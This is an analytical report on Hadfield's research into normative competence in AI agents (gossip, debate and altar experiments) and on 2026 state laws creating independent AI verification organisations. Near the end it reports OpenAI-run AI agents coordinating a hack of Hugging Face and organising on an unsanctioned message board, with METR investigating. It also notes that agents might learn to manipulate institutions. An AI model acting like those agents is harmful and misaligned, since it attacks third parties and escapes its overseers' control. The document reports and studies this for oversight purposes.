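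This experiment shows that a visible authority can help simple learners coordinate, but it has two main limits. The environment rewarded agents for punishing correctly, whereas a Turkana herder who helps recover goats gets no automatic reward. The altar also always showed red, although the argument for such institutions is that they let a group change its rules without collapsing. The most informative test would be to switch the altar to green and measure how long the agents take to follow. The draft is anonymous, as conference submissions often are, so it doesn't show who funded the work.

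*Normative Modules* (2024) applies the idea to generative agents, which use a language model to decide what to do. In a simulated orchard with several possible authorities, agents with an added "normative module" were quicker to identify the authority the group followed and adjust their behaviour to it. The paper warns that agents able to choose between institutions might learn to manipulate them.

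### Gossip and debate among language models

Groups also enforce norms through talk. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-authored, studies whether gossip can keep self-interested language-model agents cooperating. In each round of the main game, one agent decides whether to give up an amount *c* so that another agent gains a larger amount *b*. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, with a different partner.

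Without gossip, the new partner knows nothing about the donor's past, so a selfish agent should never give. With gossip, each recipient posts a public message about how the donor behaved, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. A donor gives up *c* points to earn a good reputation, which can bring *b* points one round later. If an agent values next round's points at a fraction *γ* of today's, giving is worthwhile when *γb* is at least *c*, or *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*. For example, if the donor gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 5, *γ* has to be at least 0.2. The experiments mostly used 0.99, so agents valued future points enough to make giving worthwhile.

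Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models. The table shows how often agents gave when the game had no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
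| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The increase is large for every model, although the three lowest results with gossip varied a lot between runs. Agents gradually stopped helping one that never gave. Most models also outscored a pair of cheats that praised each other and slandered everyone else. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 without saying which was good, cooperation fell sharply. The agents needed a shared understanding of what counts as approval, which fits Hadfield's emphasis on shared classification.

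But the researchers had built the gossip system and told the agents to use it. The scores imply that each agent made only about four decisions to give or refuse per run, which is a short period for observing a norm. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that the models had already learned much social reasoning in training, so the result shows what gossip adds for agents that understand reputation, but not whether agents could discover it for themselves. Agents left to themselves seem to gossip less than people. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) found less gossip on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents talk to one another, than on the human forum PTT.

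Universal selfishness remains an equilibrium even with gossip, as Zhu and colleagues note, which is also a problem for the slogan that values are the equilibrium. If nobody gives, regardless of what the messages say, no single agent gains by starting. A group can therefore be stuck with bad norms, and an AI system that only reads and follows those norms will be stuck with them too.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found a different danger in listening to the group. They had three language-model agents answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again, for two rounds, with a majority vote at the end. They tested ten combinations of three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on 100 questions from each of three sets, repeating everything five times.

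Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups on common-sense questions, compared with a vote before any discussion. It also lowered accuracy for seven of the ten on a broad knowledge test, but for only four on school mathematics. In the worst result, a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on the knowledge test. Some changes were too small to mean much, and a mixed group of all three models gained 5.6 points on the knowledge test. Agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and were most likely to do so when no other agent agreed with them. Telling them that only correct answers would earn a payoff didn't help.

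An agent that defers to the majority about short sleeves may be showing normative competence, because the majority's view is a large part of what makes the answer right. A normatively competent system would have to distinguish such questions from arithmetic, where deferring to a wrong majority is an error. The models in this study were poor at resisting the group even when the question had a correct answer. They were small for 2025 and are far behind the best models now, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

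Neither paper's acknowledgements mention AI2050. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge Canadian funders and a Korean grant, and Wynn and colleagues thank the Province of Ontario, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and the Vector Institute's sponsors for resources.

### The 2026 research agenda

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) set out a technical research agenda for normative competence and the institutions that would support it in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*. They wrote it for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. They argue that a resilient democracy needs AI agents that choose behaviour like that of its people.

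In the Turkana study, elders who skip the proper procedure lose their neighbours' help, which gives them a reason to follow it. If obedient machines collected the goats instead, the elders could ignore the villages.

Measuring progress on this agenda will require tests that don't yet seem to be finished. In February 2026, Hadfield still listed two such benchmarks as works in progress, one for language models facing norms that vary over time and between groups, and one for agents with bodies. The same list included a new normative module.

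### Written principles as the main alternative

The strongest rival to this programme is training a model on written principles and the reasons for them. Hadfield rejects the basic idea in her 2025 ICML talk, *Alignment is social*. She calls taking preferences from a document such as a constitution and putting them into a model "the wrong way to think about alignment", and says that building on this basis isn't safe. She argues in the abstract that societies align people with different preferences by getting them to act on shared judgements of what is acceptable, not by making their preferences the same. *Altared Environments* adds that AI developers lack the legitimacy to choose everyone's norms.

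The rival approach has improved since Hadfield criticised it in 2024. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude models should act in certain ways. It kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, the model should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A model that understands the reason for a rule might handle a case the rule's writers never considered, and a firm rule protects the model against following a group into a bad equilibrium.

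There is some evidence that such training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task. Training on documents about the constitution also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on the test but not on separate audits, which suggests that models learn more from reasons than from examples of correct behaviour.

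Seven months later, Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This weakens the case for relying on a document alone, but it doesn't show that the kind of system Hadfield wants would do better, since it would also need training and what it learned might be just as narrow.

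The two approaches could be combined in a constitution that requires a model to find out which norms apply where it is working and to follow them within firm limits. The legitimacy objection would still apply to those limits, because a company would write them.

None of these studies compares the two approaches on a norm that changes. The altar stayed the same colour, and a test of fictional dilemmas can't show whether a model notices that a group has revised its rules. An experiment inspired by the Turkana vignettes could place a model trained on written reasons and a model built to consult local institutions in the same online community. The moderators would change one rule by the proper procedure, then another without it. A normatively competent system should follow the first change and question the second.

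## State laws that resemble the proposal

In 2026, Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and California passed laws on the outside assessment of AI systems. All but the Illinois law use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a private body that the state designates as qualified to do the assessments. IVOs resemble the private regulators in Hadfield's proposal, but none of these states requires companies to hire one.

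### Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot

Virginia's Senate bill would originally have let organisations apply to the state's technology agency for an IVO licence, according to *SB384* (2026), a page on the Virginia politics site VPAP. Legislators reduced it to a bill requiring a study, which passed the two chambers by 84–14 and 40–0. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April, as Fathom (2026) announced. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave the commission until 1 November to report on whether an IVO framework was feasible, what it would cost, and whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" exist for the risks of AI. The last question matters most for a regulatory market, which depends on government measuring results.

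Connecticut went further and authorised a pilot programme, which its legislature put into two bills, SB 5 and HB 5222. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 on 27 May, according to *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* counts 39 sections in the law, on subjects from companion chatbots to hiring tools.

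Fathom describes the pilot's terms in HB 5222 and says SB 5 has similar language. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. The state sets safety goals, the IVOs develop technical criteria for them, and AI companies can volunteer their products for verification. A company whose product passes earns a seal of approval and can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

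This is the same division of labour as in a regulatory market, and five IVOs could compete if enough companies wanted their services. The evaluation might produce the first real data on how such bodies behave. But the data will come only from companies that volunteered, and those that expect to fail have little reason to do so.

### How California's bill changed

State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote California's SB 813, and Fathom sponsored it. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes the bill and often helps draft it. SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that support for one version is weak evidence of support for another.

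According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version of the bill would have had California's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each applicant would have needed a plan for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. If one of these organisations had certified a model that later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

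The shield gave companies a strong reason to seek certification. It also made the objection that clients will look for lenient assessors more serious, because a lenient assessor would have been selling protection from lawsuits.

By January 2026, the draft bill no longer included the presumption. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes that draft, describes a new state commission that would designate IVOs, which would certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives.

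Under the June draft, the commission would have seven members and publish two kinds of standard. Minimum standards would show whether a system met state legal requirements, and advanced standards whether it went well beyond them. IVOs would specialise in the advanced standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and everything else. Hadfield and Clark make much the same complaint about government in general.

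The final version has neither the commission nor the two standards. The Senate approved it 37–0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September together with a companion bill, AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, transparency and integrity, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

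### What SB 813 requires

The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to develop an application process for IVOs, criteria for designating them, and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation by 1 January 2028. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

When the agency writes the criteria, it must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, can say which measurements it relied on, and has staff with enough technical expertise. It must also consider an applicant's independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. It should have no "operational or management dependence" on that company. Once designated, an IVO reports each year on its methods and on any funding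 changes that affect its independence.

The law explicitly makes using an IVO voluntary, so a company can release and run any AI system in California without an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from the system, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

The table compares this with a regulatory market as Hadfield and Clark define it.

| Feature | Regulatory market | SB 813 as enacted |
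|---|---|---|
| Outcomes set by government | Yes, as a number or a principle | No; the agency sets criteria for IVOs, not for how safe AI must be |
| Licensing | Yes, once a regulator shows that its methods achieve the outcome | Similar; the agency designates IVOs for their expertise and independence |
| Compulsory purchase | Yes | No |
| Competition | Several regulators compete for companies that must choose one | Possible, but IVOs have no guaranteed clients |
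| Power to revoke | Yes, including for failing to achieve the outcome | Yes, for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest or doubtful competence |

The first row affects the last. In California, the agency might treat an IVO's approval of several dangerous models as a sign of incompetence, but it has no target to measure them against. Its other grounds for suspension, such as poor records and weak cybersecurity, concern an IVO's own conduct.

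Press reports have made the law sound stronger than it is. The law isn't limited to frontier models, and its criteria refer to systems "in operation", but Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, describes a framework for testing frontier models before their release. The 2028 deadline applies to the agency's rules, so the first IVO could come later.

Without the liability shield, companies also have less reason to volunteer. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $30 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $600,000, and verification costs $300,000 a year (all invented figures). If a presumption of reasonable care cut the chance to 0.5%, verification would reduce the expected cost by $450,000, more than its price. If an audit counted only as relevant evidence and cut the chance to 1.5%, the reduction would be only $150,000. The developer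 would then need another reason to pay, such as customers or insurers who insist on the seal.

### Illinois and the federal draft

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which makes audits compulsory. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill the legislature sent him requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see whatever material the job reasonably requires, and must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

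The Illinois bill requires developers to pay for an audit, which California does not. But the auditors mainly check whether a developer complies with the law and with a framework the developer wrote itself, so a developer could pass with a framework that is too weak. The bill requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the committee's account of it includes no state licence that an auditor could lose.

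A proposal in Congress comes closer to a regulatory market than any of the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to the Assembly committee's summary, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, receive their findings and discipline or delicense those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year, and the IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had complied with the law. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of independent verification, the centre would set the acceptable level of risk, an outcome California did not specify, with help from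 the White House science office and national security agencies.

### Supporters and opponents

Fathom also promotes voluntary verification outside California, and it put the same proposal before Minnesota's House of Representatives. When arguing for the January draft of SB 813, it compared IVOs to the body that writes American accounting standards and to LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. LEED is a fair comparison for a voluntary scheme, since developers pay for the certificate when tenants and buyers value it. It is unknown whether buyers of AI will value verification in the same way.

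The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked that SB 813 kept technical requirements out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. The group was commenting on the June draft, but its point applies even more to the enacted law, which has almost no technical content. It also answers part of Albergotti's criticism that laws like this one become outdated almost immediately.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, but neither was on the Assembly committee's July list of supporters and opponents of SB 813. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted industry, government and academics to experiment first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, with government able to block the release of models that failed. He based this proposal on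 the Federal Aviation Administration. Clark and Hadfield use that agency's reliance on Boeing's own staff as an example of failed private regulation, so how well such a system works depends heavily on who does the testing.

By the summer, TechNet mainly objected that every state was inventing its own scheme. Ohio had an IVO bill and Connecticut had its pilot, and companies could face conflicting "best practices." The January draft had also drawn opposition from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and from the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing companies. Neither group was on the July list of opponents.

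Several trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed AB 1405 partly because the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed standards. Legislators had already tried several times to require independent audits of AI, but had dropped the requirement or seen the governor veto the bill. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who could audit. On this view, SB 813 and AB 1405 create recognised auditors first, so that a later law can require companies to use them. That order is reasonable, but California hasn't committed to passing the later law.

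### Who pays the investigators

A 2026 investigation showed how hard independence can be even when everyone wants it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

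The three investigators needed AI to analyse what the agents had done. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models and warned that this could weaken the investigation. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI supplied the credits free and that the model doing the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A model might miss faults that it shares with others in its family, so the investigators depended on OpenAI technically as well as financially.

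METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept free use of the companies' models. The investigators still published an account of OpenAI's agents organising an attack on an unsanctioned message board, so the free access evidently didn't keep them quiet, but it did leave METR relying on the goodwill of the company under investigation.

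California's rule against fees that depend on the result wouldn't have changed much here, because nobody has suggested that OpenAI attached such a condition. The rule also doesn't address an IVO's hope of being hired again. The ban on operational dependence could matter more, because a strict reading might exclude an investigator who works in a company's offices and analyses the evidence with the company's own models. The Government Operations Agency will have to decide how strictly to read the ban, and a very strict reading could leave nobody able to do the work.

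Other evaluators face the same problem. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI developers, refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts credits from six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Its head, Miles Brundage, has raised the idea of a common fund that the industry would pay into. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework also suggests government money or pooled funding. A pool would make an evaluator less dependent on any one client, but it would also weaken the price competition that Hadfield and Clark count on to make private regulation efficient.

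Affiliations, as well as money, can give people reason to distrust an evaluator. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been concerned with the dangers of AI. A government that licenses verifiers would also have to settle disputes about such ties.

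### How much of this is Hadfield's influence?

Fathom's own material shows Hadfield's influence most clearly. The nonprofit calls her "a key architect of regulatory markets", and its basic scheme, the *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, divides the work as a regulatory market does, except that companies take part voluntarily. Fathom's announcement of the Connecticut vote also refers to governments' "technical deficit", Hadfield and Clark's term from 2023. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and campaigned for the Connecticut pilot, so her ideas had a documented route to legislators.

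On 17 April 2025, Hadfield also signed an open letter with 20 other scholars and experts, asking California's lawmakers to support the first version of SB 813. Fathom (2025) published the letter, whose other signatories included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* noted that some of them had opposed or stayed out of the fight over a stricter California bill the year before. The letter probably helped to make SB 813 respectable, but Hadfield was only one of 21 signatories, and it doesn't mention regulatory markets.

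Six months later she became an adviser to Fathom. When Connecticut passed its pilot, Fathom's announcement quoted her: "The architecture for trustworthy AI is no longer theoretical." It identified her as a professor at Johns Hopkins but didn't mention her role as an adviser to Fathom, so a reader could easily have taken her for an outside expert.

Neither the Senate analysis of January 2026 nor the much longer Assembly analysis of July mentions Hadfield or cites her work. The Assembly analysis relies on a book about auditing, several earlier California bills, and Anthropic. Supporters of the June draft described a "market-based" approach in which the state sets outcomes and accredited experts verify them, but they could have taken that language from Fathom. There is no public evidence that she drafted any part of these laws.

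The laws that states adopted also differ from Hadfield's proposal. Her scheme is compulsory, but the open letter praised SB 813 for being "entirely voluntary", and her statement on Connecticut welcomed an opt-in system for companies. She may regard voluntary schemes as a step towards compulsory ones. Illinois, the only state that requires outside assessment, does so through a conventional annual audit.

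Her advocacy in Canada is even harder to connect to these laws. The Toronto workshop of April 2024 recommended pilot projects, and Connecticut set one up two years later, but Fathom's announcement doesn't mention the workshop.

Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy paid for the fellowship, is another possible source of influence, but his public position doesn't match the proposal. In May 2023, five months before the award, he argued that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and should leave the job to big technology companies, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023). Hadfield agrees that governments lack the expertise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Schmidt Sciences' donations to METR are evidence that it supports independent evaluation, but not that it supports a licensed market for it.

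The open letter was published during Hadfield's fellowship and lists her universities and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, but it does not mention AI2050. Her Connecticut statement, the two bill analyses and the text of SB 813 do not mention it either. The grant may have given her time or standing that helped her advocacy, but the ideas that reached Fathom were in print before she received it.
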